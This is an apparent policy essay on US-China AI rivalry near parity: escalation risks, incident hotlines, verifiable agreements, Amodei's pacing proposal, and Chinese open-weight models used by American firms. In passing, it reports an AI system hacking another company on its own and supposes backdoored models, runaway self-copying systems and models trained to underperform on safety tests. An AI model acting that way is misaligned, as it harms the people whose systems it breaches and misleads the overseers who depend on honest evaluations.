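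Fearon expects better AI to help defenders more than attackers on the battlefield, since attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. That would help Taiwan. But he also expects long delays between an idea and a working weapon, because engineers must design it, factories must build it and soldiers must learn to use it. A defender that adopts AI late could lose before it gains the advantage.

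### Whether the approach or the arrival is more dangerous

Kreps and colleagues disagree about when the risk of war would be greatest. Kreps thinks it would be greatest before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would therefore move through it quickly and openly. She thinks that once the technology arrives, it could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret sanctions, a blockade or a troop movement.

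Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments neglect safety and security when they hurry. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other before any human understands what is happening. He also fears that a government might strike first because it believes a rival is weeks away from neutralising its nuclear weapons.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about dates. Kreps, writing in 2025, expected full artificial general intelligence in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. A faster route means something different on each timetable. Kreps also assumes that governments can see each other's test results and computing power, but the collection's editors point out that competition may make countries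 less willing to share that information.

Brundage has the stronger case for planning at parity, because a close race discourages openness and governments therefore can't rely on it. But Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause a war by itself. Near parity, either government could believe that it was slightly ahead and should act while it could, or that it was slightly behind and about to lose. Washington could reduce that risk by sharing some information about tests and computing power without speeding up development.

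### What a parity plan would have to decide

The United States would first need to decide which attacks on AI facilities count as acts of war. Mueller suggests considering how extreme an attack is and how confidently the victim can identify the attacker. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from hacking to nuclear explosions high above the country that would destroy electronics. The rules in the table are the author's illustration, and no government has adopted them.

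| Attack | Main difficulty | Possible American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing model weights | Spies do this already, and proof may be secret | Prosecution, expulsions and sanctions |
| Corrupting a training run by hacking | It may look like a software fault | A matching cyber response once the attacker is known |
| Cutting a data centre's power or cables | The attacker may hire local criminals | An armed attack if people die or hospitals lose power |
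| Killing researchers | The attacker may use proxies | An armed attack |
| Firing missiles at a data centre | Choosing a response that does not lead to nuclear war | An act of war |

Washington would have to accept similar rules for its own behaviour. If it reserved the right to hack Chinese training runs, it could hardly call Chinese hacking of American runs an act of war. Officials would also need to decide which rules to publish. A clear red line makes a threat easier to believe, but Mueller notes that it also lets an opponent safely do anything short of crossing it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules for missile strikes and deaths but leave the response to hacking vague. Whichever rules it publishes, the government should fund better ways to identify attackers, because Mueller finds no drawback to them.

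The United States also has to decide how strongly to protect model weights and data centres. Brundage reports that security experts at RAND found the leading American companies were years away from reliably stopping the most capable state hackers. Some supporters of MAIM might prefer to leave these defences weak. Delaney explains that a government that wanted sabotage to remain possible would avoid the strictest security, so that rivals could see what it was doing and would not resort to bombs. A government that wanted to race would build stronger defences and spread its training over many sites.

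There is good reason to protect weights in either event. Stolen weights can't be recovered, and a thief might pass them to a terrorist group. Brundage argues that the United States and China each benefit if the other guards its most dangerous models well, just as each benefits when the other guards its nuclear weapons. At parity, China would gain less from stealing an American model, since it would have one just as good, but it would gain as much as ever from tampering with one. Delaney notes that China might plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which could make commanders afraid to use it. Companies should therefore spend more both on keeping their models secret and on checking that nobody has altered them.

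Data centres are more difficult, because heavy defences might look like preparation for a bid. Mueller recommends measures that threaten nobody, such as building spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, and avoiding any single site whose loss would stop everything. These measures cost money from the start and reduce efficiency, so companies may resist them unless the government pays for them or makes them mandatory.

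The government would also have to decide what to signal. Mueller advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what its AI could do to other states. Trump did the opposite when he said "whoever wins AI wins", and so do companies that promise investors a technology that will change everything. Nixon said he wanted forces that Moscow could not reasonably see as a threat to disarm it. The United States could do the equivalent for AI by publicly stating that it will not use AI to threaten China's ability to retaliate, and by visibly limiting the programmes that would worry Beijing most. The statement alone would achieve little, because governments give more weight to what rivals do than to what they say. The two countries' existing pledge on human control of nuclear weapons would be a natural starting point.

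Taiwan is the most likely place for these problems to arise together. In a war over the island, either country might attack the other's AI facilities to weaken its forces or to force it to negotiate, even if the war did not start over AI. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem less outrageous once fighting had begun. Taiwan also makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use, so a war could stop new supplies to both countries while each was destroying the other's existing chips.

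Fearon describes a contest between nuclear powers as something like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the side with better weapons. Neither an American lead in AI nor its loss would settle such a contest. Whether American forces could survive the first days of a war would matter more. China's missiles already threaten US bases in the western Pacific, and better targeting would increase the threat. Fearon recommends protecting conventional missiles as the superpowers protected nuclear ones, by putting them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. Backup communications would be just as important.

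Before a crisis, Washington would need to decide which automated systems may fire without a person's approval, and who can stop them. Attacks on AI sites in mainland China could require separate approval from attacks on ships and missiles near Taiwan, so that a local commander could not widen the war by hitting a data centre that also served civilians. The two governments would need a way to tell each other quickly that an attack was a malfunction or the work of a third party. Brundage thinks existing hotlines may be too slow for a flash war, so automated systems near Taiwan would need built-in pauses long enough for someone to use the hotline.

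## Agreements with Beijing and the pace of development

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing decided to set up a hotline for AI incidents. By then they had been discussing AI on and off for more than two years and had made one joint commitment. The hotline will be useful only if both governments have agreed what to report on it.

### What the two governments have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. The Americans wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese mainly criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who takes part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, reports private American complaints that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. There was no second round,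 and a few months later the United States held a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.

The United States and China have made one commitment to each other on AI. In November 2024, they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) recounts, but neither government offered the other a way to check that it was complying.

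The Trump administration showed little interest in such talks until Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Within three weeks, a Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were discussing guardrails. In Beijing the leaders chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment but left a formal dialogue on AI for their next summit.

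That summit began at the White House on 24 September. That morning, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026), Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. The White House still announced a US-China dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Their official names use "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. But the White House gave no starting date for the AI channel, and the Greek site InfoCom noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would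 have to disclose.

Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to any "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second probably would not. The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command fits the second more easily. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*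 (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi asked in more general terms for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control.

Some analysts think Beijing is mainly stalling. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said Xi's goal in the year's three summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". That judgement covers trade and Taiwan as well as AI. The record on AI alone is slightly better, since two years earlier the two countries had no dialogue or channel on it.

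Other countries are working on rules too. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Nine days later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain would pursue it as G20 president in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

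A wider forum might suit Beijing. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts worry a deal between the two powers alone would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries through the UN. But an agreement that twenty governments can accept will probably require less of each of them.

### Making the incident channel work

In July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). If another such system broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably take it for an attack. A message within hours, explaining what had happened and how to block the system, could prevent retaliation.

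The two governments need a short list of events that each must report to the other. One possible list, which neither has adopted, would require a report within 24 hours if an AI system has entered a network in the other country without permission, a company has lost control of a system that can copy itself, or thieves have taken the weights of a Mythos-class model. The report would identify the affected computers and the official in charge, but would not describe how the model works. A vaguer duty to report "serious" incidents would let either government withhold an embarrassing one by deciding it was not serious.

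Washington can also pass on only what it has been told, so American companies would need a legal duty to inform their own government first, and quickly. The Treasury currently leads for the American side. Bessent has negotiated the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This arrangement adds a step, because the first signs of a runaway system would reach the company and the cyber agencies, not the Treasury. The Korea Times' opinion article suggests extending the Treasury talks to loss of control and crisis escalation, which would at least involve the right officials.

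A government could also abuse the channel by attacking on purpose and then using it to blame an accident. The victim would want evidence, such as logs of what the system did, before accepting this explanation. The problem gets worse at parity, when either country could plausibly have an accident serious enough to serve as an excuse.

### Whether to negotiate before or after parity

The essay China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in the spring of 2026 ahead of the Beijing summit, advised Washington to assume that China would catch up and to use the months before that to establish norms. It proposed five principles:

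1. The United States would repeat its red lines against Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure and promise not to make such attacks itself.
2. When a new model crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art, there would be a "defensive catch-up period".
3. Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model overtook the American ones.
4. Washington would offer deeper cooperation only as China's behaviour in cyberspace measurably improved.
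5. Both countries would declare a joint interest in keeping the most dangerous AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, partly through safeguards built into hardware.

The second and third principles matter most for parity. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was a catch-up period of a kind, but Anthropic chose it on its own and no Chinese company owed anything in return. Under the essay's scheme, American defenders would get the same warning of a Chinese breakthrough that Chinese defenders got of an American one. As an inducement, Washington could let Anthropic's engineers test selected Chinese firms' software with Mythos, with a cap on how much the model could be used. The essay sets no length for the catch-up period. If hospitals need four months to install a fix, a much shorter period would mostly help large technology companies.

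The essay also argues, by analogy with nuclear weapons, that a credible conversation about governing and controlling AI "will not be possible until Beijing holds comparable capabilities". This is in tension with its advice. If the claim is right, the period before parity is a good time to state principles but not to get Beijing to accept demanding limits.

In May, Bessent took nearly the opposite view, that China wanted to talk because America was ahead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer lead, partly because it would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. On this view, a country that is behind fears falling further behind and will make concessions to avoid it.

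The record slightly supports the essay. In May 2024, when Eric Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years, the Chinese delegation in Geneva complained about sanctions. By the autumn of 2026 the lead was about half a year, and Beijing had accepted a dialogue, an incident channel and a statement on military decisions. But Mythos had alarmed officials in both countries in the meantime, which could explain the change even if the shrinking gap had no effect. Beijing also made the nuclear pledge in 2024, when it was well behind.

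Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers attribute the change to Washington. They think the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. If they are right, parity would make the United States more willing to talk.

Much of the disagreement goes away once hotlines and incident reporting are considered separately from limits on training. A country that is behind loses nothing by agreeing to a hotline, but a limit on training would fix its rank. Moscow accepted limits on missiles only after it had roughly drawn level. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a deal to slow development that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington must therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. That threat works only while Washington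 controls something China needs, such as the supply of chips, and Chinese chipmakers are working to end that dependence. It therefore makes sense to settle incident reporting now, whatever the lead, and to use the time before parity to develop ways of verifying a training limit, in case both governments ever want one.

### What each side could check

A thorough inspection of an AI model would examine its weights, code and training data, and Chinese experts fear that American inspectors would use this access to gather intelligence. Geopolitechs expects Beijing to treat any proposal for such inspections as crossing a red line, but promises are hard to verify without them. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they say that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. This is more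 true of some limits than others.

The table ranks six possible agreements from the easiest to check to the hardest. The ranking is illustrative, and neither government has endorsed it.

| Agreement | What the other side could check | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | That the line works and officials answer test calls | Report late or not at all |
| No open weights for Mythos-class models | Every published model, by downloading and testing it | Let the weights leak and blame thieves |
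| Catch-up period before release | The release date and the model's abilities once it is out | Give the model to its own spies during the wait |
| No attacks on hospitals or power grids | Intrusions that defenders discover | Hire criminals, or plant code and leave it dormant |
| Shared limits on training | The number of chips and the power use of large data centres | Hide a site, rent chips abroad or disguise the work |
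| Human control of major military action | Almost nothing | Have an officer approve whatever the machine recommends |

The ban on publishing dangerous weights is easy to check because American testers could download a published Chinese model and measure its hacking ability within days. By then it would be too late to recall the copies, so the agreement would also need a private test before release. A developer could train its model to do badly on that test, so the first serious breach might succeed. But the breach would be obvious, which gives a company that wants foreign customers a reason to avoid it.

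A catch-up period is harder to check because the most important uses of a model can be kept secret. Americans could verify that a Chinese company waited 120 days before selling a model, but not that China's intelligence service waited to use it. Beijing has the same problem with American models. When Anthropic gave Mythos to its partners for defence, Beijing had only American assurances that nobody was using it for anything else.

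Defenders would check compliance with an agreement on infrastructure attacks every time they searched their own networks. They would miss some intrusions, and proving who was responsible could take months. The essay's fourth principle is difficult to apply here because a fall in the number of Chinese intrusions that Americans find could mean either that there are fewer or that China is using a better model to hide them.

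The most ambitious agreements would set shared limits on training. Inspectors could count chips at declared sites and compare the sites' electricity use with what the owners reported, but they could not tell from this whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers. A limit on chips would also weaken each year as researchers learned to do more with the same number, so the governments would have to keep renegotiating it.

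One feature of AI helps the inspectors, however. Because progress depends on multiplying compute, a small hidden site gains a cheater very little. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that 16 times the compute is worth about 13 months. If every doubling is worth the same, secretly adding 10% to a country's permitted compute would gain it about two weeks:

13 × log 1.1 / log 16 ≈ 0.45 months

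A country that secretly doubled its compute would gain just over three months, but it would need a hidden industry as large as its declared one, which is much easier to find than a small one. A secret discovery about training could still produce a large gain on permitted chips. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. This work seems worth funding even if no agreement is in sight, because developing the technology may take longer than the negotiations.

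The two governments have so far chosen agreements from the top and the bottom of the table. They can test the incident channel, but they accepted human control of military action even though they can't check it at all. A government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war, so it gives up little by promising, and a rival that broke the promise would mostly endanger itself. Both sides could partly check limits on training, but cheating might bring a lasting advantage, so partial checks may not be enough.

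### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed deliberately slowing the development of frontier models. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared a few days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned over safety. Amodei wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

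Amodei's proposal has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, including desks, badges and laptops, so they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to how fast they advance. They would need government help with this, including antitrust waivers. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei would keep restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and act against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

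The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. The White House later recommended similar steps to the whole industry in an Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

That second essay appeared on 30 November and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general power to pace the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*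 (2026) reports that Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version. It waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

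The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that they can be enforced. Companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they are protecting trade secrets. This is discouraging for the third step, because a Chinese company facing foreign inspectors will hold back more than a company that invited its inspectors.

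### How much time a lead buys

Amodei accepts that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes. The arithmetic is simple if China keeps developing at its usual speed. Let L be the American lead in months and r the speed of American development as a fraction of normal. The lead then lasts for

T = L / (1 − r)

If American developers slowed to half speed while Chinese developers kept their full pace, the United States would lose one month of its lead every two months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the lead at 6.5 months, which would last 13 months at that rate.

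A smaller slowdown makes the lead last longer but gives safety researchers no more extra time. At half speed, the lead lasts 13 months, in which the Americans make 6.5 months of progress, so the researchers gain 6.5 months. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 26 months, and the researchers again gain 6.5. Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the whole lead. If Washington also wanted to keep four months of the lead so that hospitals could repair their software, it could give up only 2.5 months, which would allow five months at half speed.

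If the United States slowed down, China probably would too, because its developers learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, and that Washington could therefore regulate without waiting for a deal. For example, if both countries were advancing at the same speed and half of China's speed depended on following the Americans, a US drop to half speed would slow China to three-quarters. The gap would then close half as fast as it would if China continued at full speed.

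| American lead at the start | Lasts, if China stays at full speed | Lasts, if China drops to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (average Chinese lag in 80,000 Hours) | 13 months | 26 months |
| 4.4 months (Kimi K3 on the September data) | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| None | No time | No time |

In the right-hand column, a 6.5-month lead allows 13 months of delay, which is at the low end of what Amodei wants. The result depends on the assumed half, which nobody has measured. The benefit also disappears as China catches up, because Chinese developers who have drawn level have no leader to copy, and an American slowdown would no longer slow them much.

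### Pacing between equals

At parity, a country that slowed to half speed alone would be six months behind after a year. Without speeding up, its rival would have gained about the lead that Washington now spends so much to preserve. Two equals can slow down together without changing their relative position, but neither can safely go first. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) starts from the same problem before surveying ways to verify a slowdown, and concludes that a unilateral one doesn't work.

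An agreement would work only if cheating could be detected before the cheater gained anything important. If both countries agreed to develop AI at half speed and one secretly returned to full speed, it would gain one month of lead every two months. Because public test scores contain error, outsiders can be confident that a gap exists only when it reaches about three and a half months, so the cheating would continue for about seven months before the scores revealed it. If the cheater kept its best model private, the scores might never reveal it.

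Whether seven months is too long depends on how quickly AI self-improvement would widen a small lead, which has long been disputed. If rivals can copy each advance, a country that kept to the agreement could return to full speed and catch up. If small leads grow quickly, it might not be able to catch up, so it would want inspectors inside the data centres from the start. The people most worried about self-improvement therefore want pacing the most, but they also need the strictest checks, which Beijing is least likely to allow.

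### Safety rules that cost little speed

Most safety rules would slow development by much less than half. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued this in November 2025, calling the effect of safety rules on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". By its estimate, America's advantage in compute amounted to a lead of one to two years, and a testing requirement would use up very little of that.

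By the formula, a rule that slowed American developers by 2% would shorten their lead by about a week per year, so a 6.5-month lead would last 27 years. Even if the two countries started at parity, the United States would be only a week behind after a year, a gap too small for any existing test to detect. Some rules might help the United States stay ahead. For example, better security for model weights slows a company slightly, but it also stops a rival from stealing a year's work.

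Delaying releases can also do little harm. Geopolitechs describes a fear in Washington that reviewing models before release would let China catch up. ChinaTalk argues instead that if American companies hold each model back for six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new material to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. At parity this benefit would be smaller, and American customers could buy the newer Chinese model during the delay.

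The waiting period in Amodei's second essay would slow progress only slightly now, but it may slow it much more later. Suppose a new model makes research a fifth faster than the previous one did. Keeping it out of research for 90 days then forgoes 18 days of progress at the old pace. If a later model made research five times as fast, the same wait would forgo 360 days. The rule is meant to have this effect, since it is supposed to slow development just as self-improvement begins. But a rival that had caught up and did not wait could then gain a lead of almost a year. Congress could adopt the rule today without Beijing's agreement, provided that the law let an agency shorten the wait if Beijing refused to match it.

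Fist and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and slowing development only after a company crosses one. The government would then give companies incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and most of their 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful either way.

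### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump has ruled out a slowdown. After the September summit, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was leading (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, however, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). In an October poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

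Bessent objects on grounds of defence. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Mythos gives his argument some support, but by September maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws it had found in open-source code. Slower development at the frontier would give them time to work through the backlog before a more capable model added to it.

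Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out smaller competitors. That danger is real for any scheme that waives antitrust law, and it would be a reason to limit the waivers to safety standards.

Beijing rejected Amodei's September essay at once. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, which saw an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". These critics can point to Amodei's own text. He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world,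 and he would ask China to slow down while the United States continued to deny it chips. To Beijing, that looks like a request to stay in second place. The Commerce Department published its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which is unlikely to have helped.

At parity, a request for a joint slowdown would be more even-handed, because both countries would be giving up the same thing. Washington would still have to decide whether to keep its chip controls during the slowdown. If it kept them, Beijing could argue that both the agreement and the controls were slowing China down. If it lifted them, China could use the slowdown to build up compute and then leave the agreement in a stronger position than when it joined. A fixed ceiling on each country's compute might satisfy both, but the United States has several times as much compute as China and would have to justify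 a higher ceiling for itself.

Some Chinese experts ask why a country without a federal AI law should lead the discussion of AI safety, and suggest that Americans who fear frontier AI should first regulate their own companies. Domestic rules that place little burden on companies would be a good answer, and Congress could pass them without Beijing's agreement. It would be harder to reassure the Chinese observers who doubt that any American promise will outlast the president who made it. They fear that a later administration could abandon a deal and then use China's disclosures under it as evidence of bad faith. Sharing incident reports would be the safest way to start, because each report is useful as soon as it arrives and reveals little that a later president could use against China.

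## Markets, allies and Chinese open-weight models

Even if the US and China agreed on safety rules, their companies would still compete for customers, few of whom need the best model. For an easy job like building a coffee shop's website, a customer has little reason to pay twelve times as much for Fable 5 as for Alibaba's model.

The value of a slightly better model depends on the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model completes a task 95% of the time and a Chinese one 92%. If success is worth $10, as it might be for answering a customer complaint, the American model is worth 30 cents more per task. If success is worth $10,000, as it might be for finding a serious flaw in a bank's software, the American model is worth $300 more. Buyers will look mainly at price for the first kind of task and mainly at quality for the second. This may be why Chinese models can be widely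 used while their makers earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. As the gap in quality narrows, buyers choose on price for more jobs.

Trust also affects which model buyers choose, and it doesn't always favour the American one. A bank may pay extra for a model it believes has no hidden instructions, but a company that wants to keep its data on its own computers may prefer open weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that open weights give businesses more control over data, deployment and running costs.

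### The AI Plus plan

China's government has set national targets for AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline called AI Plus, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) should exceed 70% by 2027 and reach 90% by 2030, according to a translation of the guideline by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

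The government did not specify what these are percentages of. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* takes 70% to mean a share of China's population. On that reading, China is roughly on schedule. It had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). At that rate, China would reach 980 million users, or 70% of its 1.4 billion people, around the end of 2027.

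The 2030 target makes less sense as a share of people, because it would require 1.26 billion users and about a sixth of the population is under 15. Officials may have meant devices or businesses instead. If they count devices, China could meet the target as people replace their phones, whether or not they use the AI in them.

A related plan for manufacturing calls for officials to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. This target is easier to check because the companies can be counted, though being selected doesn't prove that a factory produces more. Vague targets can still have real effects in China, because local officials and banks use them to decide where to put money.

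### Whether China is ahead in using AI

The case that China is winning on AI adoption starts with its use of AI in industry. According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in a report that using AI in factories, logistics and robotics gives China real-world data to improve its models. The commission also thought that China's open models let its developers work close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

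Measurements of adoption are more mixed. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI from activity on more than a billion Windows devices, then adjusts for other devices. Its figures, reported in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), put the United States well ahead of China. But Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) summarises a report by China's official internet research centre that puts Chinese use above 50%.

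A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large companies are more likely to use it. In China, more than 30% of large manufacturers use AI, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* (2026).

| Measure | United States | China |
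|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using AI, by Microsoft's method | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| People using generative AI, from national sources | About 41%, for work (November 2025) | Over 50%, for any purpose (June 2026) |
| Companies using AI, from national sources | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment | Over 30% of large manufacturers |

The American figure in the second row comes from a survey of individuals cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a San Francisco Federal Reserve note.

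Only the first row uses the same method for each country, and even its Chinese number is doubtful. Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). A method based on Windows computers might also miss people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The official Chinese figure may be too high, since someone who asks a chatbot one question could count as a user. Most of this use is simple, with 76% of Chinese users asking AI to answer questions. We can infer little from that about whether factories or offices have become more productive.

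The United States has the best AI models but ranked only 21st in the share of working-age people using AI in the second quarter of 2026. Its share rose to 33.0%, far below those of the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (64.3%), according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). American firms are also adopting AI fairly slowly. Between 17% and 20% of them used it from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

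People who say China is winning often mean that foreigners use Chinese models, and they have better evidence for this than for the claim that the Chinese economy uses AI well. The top six models on one global ranking of AI use were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). But if a ranking counts the amount of text that models process, a cheap model sorting millions of emails will rank above an expensive one that solves a few hard problems. Chinese developers seem to be doing very well in cheap, high-volume work. The evidence does not show that China as a whole gains more from AI than the United States does, and the only comparison that uses the same method for both countries suggests the opposite.

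### Chinese models inside American companies

Some of that high-volume work is in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance.

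The investigation produced figures for actual use, which are more informative than download counts. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had used 25 families of Chinese models, each costing it at least $5,000 to run. Some of the 25 may be small projects, since $5,000 is a low threshold. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so none of this use would appear in sales figures.

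The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model that it said performed comparably to top American models at a fraction of the cost. It disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi (Jones 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but they worry more about hidden behaviour and dependence on Chinese models. A coding model might, for example, write insecure code only for certain customers, and ordinary tests might never reveal it. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme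 to remove and replace Chinese equipment.

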